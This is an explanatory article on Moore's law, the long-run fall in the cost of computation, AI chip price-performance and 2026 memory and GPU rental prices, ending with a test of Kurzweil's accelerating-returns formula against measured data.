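# Moore's law multiplied by growth in chip output: how fast computing power grows, and whether it leads to a singularity

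## Moore's law, the cost of computation and the output of chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who published the first version in 1965. People also use the name more broadly for the roughly exponential fall in the cost of computation since the 1940s, which began before chips existed. Over the same decades, factories have produced more and more computing hardware, so total computing power grows faster than it would from either trend alone. This has prompted the suggestion that growth in computing power could speed up its own further growth, so that computing power would reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

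### Transistors, chips and wafers

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. Enough of them, wired together, can store numbers and do arithmetic. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of semiconductor (nearly always silicon) that carries many transistors and the wiring between them.

Factories make chips in batches on thin discs of silicon called wafers, typically 300 millimeters across. As Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *How AI Chips Are Made*, the factory processes the whole wafer together. It coats the surface with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, etches away material through the resulting gaps, and repeats this for further layers. The process takes hundreds of steps and forms trillions of transistors. Another plant then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies, tests them and packages the good ones. The share of chips without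 defects is called the yield.

The cost of a chip depends mostly on its area and on the steps needed to pattern the wafer, and hardly at all on the number of transistors. Shrinking transistors therefore makes each one cheaper, as long as the finer process increases the number of transistors per wafer by a larger factor than it increases the cost of the wafer.

### What Moore claimed

Moore was directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor when a trade magazine asked him for a ten-year forecast. The resulting article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), starts from cost. Adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper, because the same silicon in the same package carries more of them. Past some point, yields drop and the cost per component rises again. At any date, then, there is a number of components per chip at which each component costs least.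 Moore put that number at 50 in 1965. It had doubled roughly every year, and he saw no reason it should not continue to do so for ten more, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

The article also contains a cost forecast, which has had much less attention. In 1970, the chip with the lowest cost per component would have about 1,000 components, each at a tenth of the 1965 cost. With twenty times as many components, the chip would cost about twice as much as in 1965. A tenfold fall in five years means the cost per component halves every eighteen months, which is clearly slower than a yearly doubling of components.

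Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) explained why the number of components on the most complex chips had increased about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chip area had grown about 20-fold and finer lines had increased component density about 32-fold, for a combined factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly the removal of wasted space between components. Little wasted space was left, so he expected at most another factor of four from that source and a slowdown in doubling to about every two years by the end of the decade.

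The slowdown came sooner. In a later speech, Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, explained that he had delayed it because he knew of densely packed memory chips that Intel was about to launch. Stray radiation from packaging materials turned out to corrupt them, Intel never sold them as memories, and the curve bent at once. He added that he should have trusted his own decomposition. Area and line width alone, extended forward, fitted the next twenty years better than the round figure of two years did. (A factor of 640 in sixteen years is a doubling about every 21 months.)

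According to Mollick's (2006) history of the law, Moore credited Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology with later coining the name, and Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, spread it through two popular articles in 1977. Noyce reprinted Moore's graph but dropped the qualification that it covered only the most complex chips. Moore had plotted no data for 1965 to 1968, when few products came near the limit of what factories could make, so the line looked smoother than the industry's real history. Mollick argues that Moore's law is several laws that replaced one another, first about the cheapest number of components, then about memory density, then about processor speed. The popular version, in which performance doubles every eighteen months, comes from another Intel executive, David House, who reasoned that chips would gain from faster transistors as well as more of them.

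Moore's law also came to include falling cost. If a chip's price stays the same while its transistor count doubles, the cost per transistor halves, and Intel's *Press Kit* now defines the law as a doubling "with minimal rise in cost". In the 1995 speech, Moore estimated that a transistor had become about ten million times cheaper since 1960. That is a halving about every eighteen months, the same pace his 1965 cost forecast implied, though both numbers are rough. He also said that the name had by then come to cover almost anything in the industry that approximates a straight line on semi-log paper.

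### Growth factors, doubling times and logarithmic charts

A semi-log chart has an ordinary scale for time and a logarithmic scale for the quantity. On the logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A straight line on such a chart means a constant growth rate, and so exponential growth (Our World in Data, *What is Moore's Law?*, 2023).

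Suppose some quantity measured on a factory's chips starts at 100 units and doubles every two years. It reaches 141 after one year, 200 after two, 3,200 after ten and 102,400 after twenty. On an ordinary chart the first decade would look almost flat, but on a logarithmic chart both decades rise by the same amount. The growth factor, the number by which the quantity is multiplied each year, is about 1.41. A growth factor of *g* gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln *g* years, or about 0.693 / ln *g*. For example, a growth factor of 1.5 gives a doubling time of about 1.7 years.

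When computation per dollar grows by 41% a year, the cost of a computation falls by 29% a year, since 1/1.41 is 0.71, so the same trend can be reported as either figure. Growth figures also depend on whether the rate is annual or continuous. Mollick fitted a curve to the density of 43 memory chips and reported growth of 31% a year, or a doubling about every 26 months. At 31% compounded once a year, density would take nearly 31 months to double. The two reported figures come close to agreeing only if the 31% is a continuous rate, the exponent of the fitted curve.

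### Four quantities that go by one name

Transistors per chip is what Moore counted. It is a fact about manufacturing, and nobody buys a computer for it.

Performance per chip is the number of operations a chip can carry out each second. More transistors help, but so do better designs. Mollick gives the example of Intel's 486 processor, which went from 20 million instructions a second in 1989 to 41 million in 1991 with no change in its transistor count. Chips for artificial intelligence (AI) have also gained from less precise arithmetic. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Little further gain is possible this way. Performance also depends on the task. A November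 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the year's growth in AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations, but at 4.6-fold when measured as capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips.

Performance per dollar, or price-performance, is the inverse of the cost of computation. (Over long periods the dollars need adjusting for inflation.) It can improve even as chips get more expensive. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, charged $5,700 for its flagship P100 in 2016 and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022. By Epoch AI's figures, the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Because it also costs six times as much, one H100 does the work of about a hundred P100s. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, however. A seventeenfold improvement in six years is a doubling about every eighteen months, while Epoch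 AI estimates a doubling every two and a half years across chip generations.

The cost of a given AI result depends even less directly on transistors. One measure is the price of using the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that this price has fallen about 13-fold a year, six times faster than the price of computation. In one case, the price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months.

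Most of such a fall must come from something other than hardware. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline, of five- to tenfold a year, and tried to separate its causes. They looked only at open-weight models, which anyone may run, so competition keeps profit margins thin. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about three a year that they attribute to better algorithms.

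These numbers depend heavily on the method. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that over 2025 and 2026 prices fell by only about a tenth each year when measured as statistical agencies measure software, and by about half each year after adjustment for the quality of the models. Prices per completed task stopped falling, because newer models process far more text before they answer. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest route to each score, and Gundlach and colleagues found declines smaller by almost a factor of two when they included models that were not the best value at their level. A better algorithm gets more out of a chip without adding to the world's stock of computing power, so its gains belong in a separate calculation from the one that multiplies cheaper computation by more chips.

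### Output and installed stock

Output is the computing power that manufacturers make or sell in a given period, such as a year. The installed stock is the computing power that has accumulated over time and still runs.

Counting chips is a poor way to measure computing power, since a new chip does more than an old one. Counting money is not much better, because this year's chip may cost the same as last year's and be much more powerful, as Neil Thompson, a research scientist at MIT, told MIT News. For AI hardware, a common unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations each chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on paper, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The choice of unit changes the measured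 growth rate. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

Suppose output doubles every year and nothing wears out. Yearly output of 1, 2, 4 and 8 then builds a stock of 1, 3, 7 and 15. The latest year accounts for more than half of all output so far, and the stock soon doubles at nearly the same pace as output. A stock can keep growing for years after output stops growing, but at a falling rate. If output stays at 8, the stock grows 53% to 23, then 35% to 31.

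AI chips have multiplied even faster than in this example. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, a growth factor of 2.5 a year. At that pace, the last two years of shipments make up about 84% of the total, so the database can leave out retired chips without much error. This wouldn't work for a slow-growing industry, where old machines are a large part of the stock.

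### Three kinds of growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. In double-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises exponentially, but the quantity stays finite at every date. Finite-time growth follows an equation whose solution reaches infinity at a definite date, for instance because each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

The table follows one example of each, with *t* in years. All three start at 1 and reach 2 in year ten.

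| Year | Exponential: 2^(*t*/10) | Double-exponential: 2^(2^(*t*/10) − 1) | Finite-time: 1/(1 − *t*/20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 30 | 8 | 128 | no value |
| 40 | 16 | 32,768 | no value |

For the first ten years, the columns are too close to tell apart with ordinary, noisy data. In year five, the double-exponential and finite-time curves agree to two decimal places, although the finite-time curve reaches infinity fifteen years later and the double-exponential curve can continue forever. An upward bend on a logarithmic chart rules out plain exponential growth, but it does not by itself point to a singularity, because that depends on the process behind the curve.

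Computing has at least two such processes, one that makes computation cheaper and one that increases chip output. If cost falls exponentially while output rises exponentially, how fast does total computing power grow?

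## How the cost of computation has fallen since the nineteenth century

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) contains the record of computing costs that goes back furthest. It covers the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. Over that span, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, and almost all of the fall came after the Second World War.

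### Clerks, calculators and computers on one scale

It is hard to compare a clerk with an adding machine, or an adding machine with a modern PC. Nordhaus defined one unit of computer power as the speed of a person who, working by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Commercial machines before World War II did almost nothing but add, so he rated them on addition time and treated multiplication as repeated addition.

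He used formulas to measure the performance of early electronic computers. One, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, divides the information an operation handles by the average time an operation takes. The information depends on the machine's memory and word length, and the average counts additions seven times as heavily as multiplications. Another formula, by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, also includes the time a machine spends on input and output, and Knight fitted it to the performance of real machines. Benchmarks are available for recent decades. They time a computer on a fixed set of programs, such as a chess game, a file compressor or a crash simulation.

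Small errors can accumulate in an index that chains several measures together. To check for this, Nordhaus had a colleague time 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on an ordinary Dell computer. Using those times, Moravec's formula gave a speed 470 billion times that of a person, compared with 410 billion in the chained index. The two estimates are very close for a comparison spanning eleven orders of magnitude, though the test covered only simple arithmetic.

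The early data are much weaker. One source is a 1909 pamphlet in which Burroughs, an adding machine maker, reported that a clerk who needed nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand needed a minute and a half with one of its machines. The operator's skill could also matter more than the device. At a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion finished an addition task in 75 seconds, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator took 120. Yet holders of the lowest Japanese abacus license were only about 10% faster than people working by hand. Estimates for some early machines differ by a factor of three.

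To convert speed into cost, Nordhaus calculated each machine's cost per hour of use. He assumed a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added operating costs. None of these assumptions fits every machine, but an error of 10 or 20% is negligible next to a trillionfold fall in cost.

### The total gain and the rates by period

The abstract of the 2007 paper gives the improvement since manual calculation as a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard. The body of the paper gives slightly different figures. Speed rose about 2 trillion-fold, computation per inflation-adjusted dollar about 7 trillion-fold, and computation per hour's wages about 73 trillion-fold. The last figure is the largest because wages rose much faster than prices.

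Very little of this fall in cost happened before the Second World War. The calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. In *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier draft of the same study, Nordhaus (2002) found that computation became slightly more expensive between 1850 and 1940. A statistical test on the later data gives 1944 as the most likely year for the break in the trend, although it cannot clearly distinguish 1944 from the years around it.

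The table converts the 2007 estimates into ordinary annual growth of price-performance, after inflation.

| Period | Growth in price-performance per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

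The growth rates since 1945 compound to a factor of nearly 3 trillion. The rates for individual decades are less certain than the total. The 2002 draft, which starts its decades at round-numbered years, gives growth of 67% a year in the 1940s, 59% in the 1950s, about 30% in both the 1960s and the 1970s, 70% in the 1980s and 80% after 1990. Both versions show a slowdown in the middle of the period, but at different times, and Nordhaus wrote that he could not determine when it happened or why. The slowdown and later recovery complicate any claim, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, that the fall in cost is speeding up.

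Writers on AI often quote a rate of 55% a year. It comes from the abstract of the 2001 version of Nordhaus's paper, *The Progress of Computing*, and covers 1940 to 2001. The 2002 draft gives about 50%, and the 2007 paper gives 45% since 1945. The 2007 figure is a continuous rate, equal to 57% a year compounded annually, so the estimate did not fall with each revision. All three versions imply that price-performance doubled about every 1.5 to 1.75 years.

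Other datasets broadly agree. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared several and found that instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold every five to six years since the 1940s, or 50 to 60% a year. Two of the three series behind this finding draw on Moravec's data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For floating-point operations, the arithmetic on fractional numbers that science relies on, AI Impacts preferred an estimate of tenfold every 7.7 years, or 35% a year.

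Estimates also depend on which programs a benchmark contains. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar rose 86% a year on Nordhaus's index but 68% on WorldBench, a test built from everyday PC software. Nordhaus nevertheless suspects he has understated the long-run gain, because the price of a century-old calculator cannot reflect the fact that it could not run a weather model.

### What drove each era

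The break in the 1940s came from replacing moving parts with electronics. The Harvard Mark I of 1944 used relays, which are mechanical switches operated by an electric current, and did about three additions a second. ENIAC, completed two years later, used vacuum tubes and did 5,000. Building a bigger mechanical computer had made calculation faster but not cheaper. In the 2002 draft's data, a computation on the Mark I cost about as much as a clerk's had in 1890, while one on ENIAC cost less than a two-hundredth of that.

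Transistors replaced tubes in the late 1950s, and microprocessors, which put a computer's whole processor on one chip, arrived in 1971. The doubling of components per chip therefore explains only part of the decline in cost per computation, which had been under way for twenty years when Moore made his forecast. Between 1982 and 2001, computer power also grew faster than growth in transistor counts alone can explain, by 18 percentage points a year on Nordhaus's 2007 estimate and by 12 on his earlier one.

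The fastest stretch ran from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. Nordhaus's medians allow a rough decomposition of it. Between the computers of the 1980s and those of 2000 to 2006, the cost of a computation fell about 350,000-fold. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose about 220-fold. Total computer power rose about 5,600-fold, so each clock step must have accomplished some 25 times as much work. That leaves a factor of about 60 from cheaper machines, as personal computers took over from minicomputers and mainframes. (Medians do not multiply exactly, so these factors are only approximate.)

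The rise in clock speed depended on a pattern called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. If a new manufacturing process shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lowers the voltage in proportion, the transistor takes up about half the area and switches about 1.4 times as fast. Its power use is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half, of its former level. A chip of the same area can therefore hold twice as many of these faster transistors without drawing more power.

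Around 2004, chip voltages stopped falling in step with transistor size. Transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage grows quickly as designers lower the voltages at which transistors switch. Without lower voltages, a faster clock made a chip hotter, and clock speeds stalled within a couple of years. Manufacturers instead put several processor cores on each chip, which helps with jobs that divide into parallel parts but hardly helps with other jobs.

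### The slowdown after 2005

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They matched benchmark scores for central processors (CPUs, the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers) to the chips' prices and estimated separate trends before 2005, from 2005 to 2015, and after 2015. For graphics processors (GPUs), whose many small cores suit the parallel arithmetic of AI, they used figures from Epoch AI. They state their results as base-10 logarithms, so a reported decline of "1.4%" a year is a little over 3% in ordinary terms. The table gives the converted figures.

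| Period | CPUs, average of four benchmarks | GPUs | Official chip price index, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 57% | no data | 6% |
| 2005–2015 | 23% | 39% (from 2006) | 5% |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 21% | 3% |

The 3% figure for CPUs probably overstates the slowdown. Two of the four benchmarks measure throughput, or how many tasks a chip finishes in a given time, and price-performance on these still grew by 10 to 12% a year after 2015. The other two measure how quickly a chip completes one task, which extra cores do little to speed up. On one of those, for floating-point work, a dollar bought 13% less performance each year. Leaving that benchmark out raises the average to about 9%. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar uses may have pushed up the prices of chips that are good at floating-point arithmetic.

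The overall slowdown in price-performance growth depends on how much computing moved to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no data on quantities, so they tried several assumptions about the GPU share. Combined price-performance grew about 4% a year after 2015 if GPUs made up only 5% of computing by 2022, and 21% a year if they made up half.

AI Impacts had noticed a slowdown earlier. Computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years over the preceding quarter-century, but data from roughly 2011 to 2017 suggested that the next tenfold drop was on course to take 10 to 16 years. Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, estimated about twelve years, an improvement of 21% a year, using the theoretical speeds of GPUs and a large collection of benchmark scores. She described the records as a mess of conflicting numbers. Errors of a factor of a hundred can easily hide a trend over half an order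 of magnitude, even though a trend over fifteen orders of magnitude would still be visible. Still, Coyle and Hampton later found the same 21% a year for GPUs over a partly different period, so the slowdown of the 2010s is hard to attribute to noise alone.

### Has the cost per transistor stopped falling?

Recent manufacturing processes need more steps and more expensive equipment, so the cost per transistor may have stopped falling even while transistors kept shrinking. Chipmakers don't disclose their manufacturing costs, so outsiders have to estimate them from prices.

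Economists can track the price of computing hardware by comparing the number of transistors the chip industry produces with what customers paid for them. Byrne and colleagues built such an index, and Coyle and Hampton report that it shows a milder slowdown from the late 2000s than the official figures do. This doesn't suggest that transistors abruptly stopped getting cheaper.

Comparing two Nvidia chips gives a cruder check. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. Nvidia says the GB300's processor has 208 billion transistors, 13.6 times the P100's 15.3 billion. The price per transistor therefore fell by about 60% in nine years. At that rate it takes nearly seven years to halve, compared with about eighteen months in Moore's estimate for 1960 to 1995.

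These are selling prices, which include Nvidia's profit and the cost of much more memory, so the cost of making a transistor has probably fallen faster than this. But even if the price per transistor had not changed, the GB300 would still do about fifteen times as much computation per dollar, because it does that much more computation per transistor. Most of the recent improvement in AI chips has come from design, including circuits that do little except multiply matrices (large grids of numbers). Design improvements could also run out, but they do not depend on cheaper transistors.

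### AI chips since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). This growth rate is similar to Nordhaus's long-run average and more than double the GPU rate that Coyle and Hampton found for 2015 to 2022, but the measures are too different for a close comparison. Nordhaus timed whole computers on actual tasks, whereas Epoch AI compares chip specifications.

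For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divides the total computing performance of the AI chips sold by the total amount buyers spent on them, so each chip's performance per dollar is weighted by the money spent on it. The data cover 24 chip models. Epoch AI then fits an exponential trend to the twelve quarterly figures.

Growth around this trend was uneven. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, while most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Blackwell chips took about a fifth of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and almost four-fifths a year later. The better of the two Blackwell models offers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. The 49% figure therefore reflects one period of slow growth and one change of chip generation, which is limited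 evidence for a growth rate. Using only the first and last quarters would give about 40% a year.

The performance figures are the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. Real programs run slower, often because the processor is waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If peak speed grows faster than memory speed, the estimate overstates what buyers gain.

Number formats are another difficulty, since it is debatable whether a chip that gains speed from shorter numbers does more computation. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers that exactly doubles the speed counts as no gain. This avoids counting a loss of precision as progress, but it leaves out a real gain for users whose models run just as well on 8-bit numbers. The H100-equivalent used to count installed capacity makes no such adjustment.

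Prices are the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate. Most AI chips have no list price, so Epoch AI infers one from reported deals and executives' statements. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, and the estimate values these chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers more than twice the performance per dollar of Nvidia's best chip, but part of the advantage arises because Nvidia's prices include its profit margin. The estimate also uses a single price for each chip except the H100, so it leaves out later discounts and increases.

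### Why official price indexes show less progress

Official US statistics show a much slower decline in computer prices. From 1969 to 2004, the government's price index for computers and peripherals implies that a dollar bought about 21% more computing each year, after inflation. Nordhaus's measure gives 66% over almost the same years. Over 35 years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 70,000.

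This is partly because the official category includes printers, terminals and storage, which have not improved as quickly as processors. Some comparisons also set growth rates beside price declines. In the 2002 draft, Nordhaus notes that his estimate of a 41% annual fall in nominal prices is equivalent to a 73% annual rise in real performance, and he attributes most of the apparent disagreement between academic studies to such mismatched comparisons.

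A more serious difference is how each side adjusts for quality. Official indexes use a hedonic method, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or disk size, and subtracts the value of any improvement from the price. They do not run benchmarks. If a component's price does not reflect how much it speeds up the machine, the index will be inaccurate, and there are signs that this happens. In one careful study of PCs from the early 1990s, the estimated value of processor speed changed more than tenfold from one year to the next.

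A computer's price also covers more than its processor. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, of which the processor accounted for $218. The rest paid for things such as the disk drives, case and preinstalled software, whose prices fall more slowly. Nordhaus considers this the more important reason for the gap, although his own example doesn't support this. If the computing share of a machine had shrunk from 100% to 25% over forty years, the correction would raise the annual price decline only from 45% to 48%.

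The official statistics for chips alone used to come much closer to Nordhaus's estimates. The US price index for semiconductors fell almost as fast between 1990 and 2004 as his cost of computation did over a similar period. The official index in Coyle and Hampton's comparison barely moved even in the early 2000s, but it is a poor guide to the price of processors because it covers a mixed category of "other" semiconductor devices and parts, including wafers and heat sinks.

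An official index is meant to measure the value of everything a computer buyer gets, and it belongs in calculations of economic output. A measure of performance is the right one for total computing power, provided that it covers the kind of performance users need.

### Rents and memory prices in 2026

Computation became more expensive for many buyers in 2026. The cost of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose nearly 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Capacity to rent at short notice had sold out for every type of GPU. The rent on a chip normally falls as better ones appear, and the H100 was by then more than three years old.

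Later figures are noisier. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) cites an H100 rental rate of $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month. In mid-October, one index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These numbers don't form a single series because prices vary with contract length, but all are above the October 2025 level.

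Renting newer chips lowered the cost of computation only slightly. In the same September data, Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $6.75 an hour, just over twice the H100's rent. The B200 is rated at about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second, so each operation was only about 10% cheaper. Buyers who could afford to purchase chips outright gained far more from the new generation than renters did.

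Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised hourly rates across the wider market, at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median rate for chips released from 2024 onward rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Most of those chips were not yet for rent in October 2024, so much of the increase probably comes from more powerful models being added. Over the same period, the median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023 and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones.

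Memory prices rose much further. Contract prices for DRAM, the working memory in nearly all computers, rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to estimates by the market researcher TrendForce in Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). If they rise another 10 to 20% in the fourth quarter, as TrendForce forecasts, they will have nearly tripled since the first. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that makers were also holding back shipments, and its industry sources expected the leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50% less over the following two to three quarters. TrendForce expects the price increases to fade during 2027 but forecasts no fall in prices, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

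An increase this large matters because AI servers need so much memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts DRAM and flash storage together at 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and projects 68% for 2027. Epoch AI's estimate includes the price of the processor module but not the rest of the server.

It is still unknown whether the chip trend held through 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still listed growth of 49% a year in November 2026, but the data behind that figure stop at the end of 2025, before nearly all of these increases.

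AI server prices also show early signs of rising. Narahari (2026), in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, relays press reports that Nvidia told large customers to expect increases of 15 to 17% on servers shipping in early 2027, because of memory costs. If price-performance would otherwise grow 49% in a year, a one-time price increase of 17% cuts that growth to about 27%. That is still well above the pace of the CPU market in the late 2010s, but a shortage can cancel a large part of a year's technical progress for buyers.

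## Whether the fall in cost is itself speeding up

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, using 49 calculators and computers from across a century. Steady exponential growth would have made a straight line on his logarithmic scale, but the points curved upward. He estimated that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He concluded that growth was double-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially. The computer scientist Jim Gray also wrote in *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals, that progress seemed to be accelerating.

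If they were right, any forecast that assumes a constant growth rate will be too low, and the error will grow every year.

### Kurzweil's formula

Kurzweil fitted his points with this formula for calculations per second per $1,000:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900, the inner power is 3.4^0, or 1, so the whole exponent is 6 − 11 = −5. Each century multiplies the 6 by 3.4, so for 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second.

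The doubling time implied by the formula is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. It halves every 57 years but never reaches zero, so the curve has a finite value at every date. Kurzweil acknowledged this. He uses "the Singularity" to mean a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow, throughout which growth rates stay finite. He explained the curve by two trends that reinforce each other. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and spending on computing keeps rising.

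Kurzweil also used the formula to estimate that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain around 2023. He put that capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he halved his estimate of the brain's capacity but kept the date.

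### How the formula has fared

The formula gives about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 and 10^17 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's average for the AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 is 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, counting an 8-bit operation as eight. That equals 1.75 × 10^14 eight-bit operations per second for $1,000, which is lower than the formula's figure for the end of 2025 by a factor of nearly 600. The formula gives 1.75 × 10^14 for mid-2017.

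Using an average is harsh on Kurzweil, because he was interested in the best machines. Google's TPU v6e is the best value for money in Epoch AI's data, at 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. It still falls short by a factor of more than 200, even though Epoch AI uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners.

It isn't obvious what should count as a calculation. For 1900, the formula gives one calculation every 28 hours. A clerk with an adding machine was thousands of times faster, and no adding machine cost enough to explain the difference, so a calculation at that date presumably means much more than one addition. Kurzweil assumed that computers after 2000 would mostly do the simple calculations of neural networks, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. This assumption doesn't make the forecast correct, because AI chips specialize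 in that kind of arithmetic and their rated speeds already include the saving. Even if each single-bit operation counted as a full calculation, the average chip would be about 70 times too expensive to match the forecast.

The base year for the dollars matters less. If Kurzweil's constant dollars are those of 2000, his $1,000 equals nearly $1,900 in 2025 dollars, and the gap for the average chip shrinks to a factor of about 300. Other adjustments would widen the gap again, because Epoch AI uses peak speeds and leaves out the rest of the server, whereas Kurzweil plotted whole machines.

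Growth rates are a cleaner test because the size of the unit cancels out. The table compares the formula's doubling time in the middle of each period with the measured one. The figures up to 2006 are Nordhaus's 2007 estimates for whole computers.

| Period | Formula (years) | Measured (years) | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 2.2 | 1.5 | Computers (Nordhaus) |
| 1955–1965 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Computers (Nordhaus) |
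| 1965–1975 | 1.7 | 1.9 | Computers (Nordhaus) |
| 1975–1985 | 1.5 | 3.2 | Computers (Nordhaus) |
| 1985–1995 | 1.4 | 0.9 | Computers (Nordhaus) |
| 1995–2006 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Computers (Nordhaus) |
| 2006–2015 | 1.1 | 2.1 | GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) |
| 2015–2022 | 1.0 | 3.6 | GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) |
| 2023–2025 | 0.9 | 1.7 | AI chips (Epoch AI) |

Kurzweil published near the end of the two fastest decades on record. The acceleration he saw was real, but it followed a slowdown that his smooth curve does not show. AI Impacts describes the same pattern in a separate set of processor prices analyzed by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Growth in instructions per second per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then recovered to a tenfold gain every three and a half years.

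Progress has been slower than the formula in every period since 2006. It has sped up since 2023 but is still slower than the formula, since the 90% confidence interval for Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Only the year in which buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips came close to the formula's pace.

### Statistical tests on a century of records

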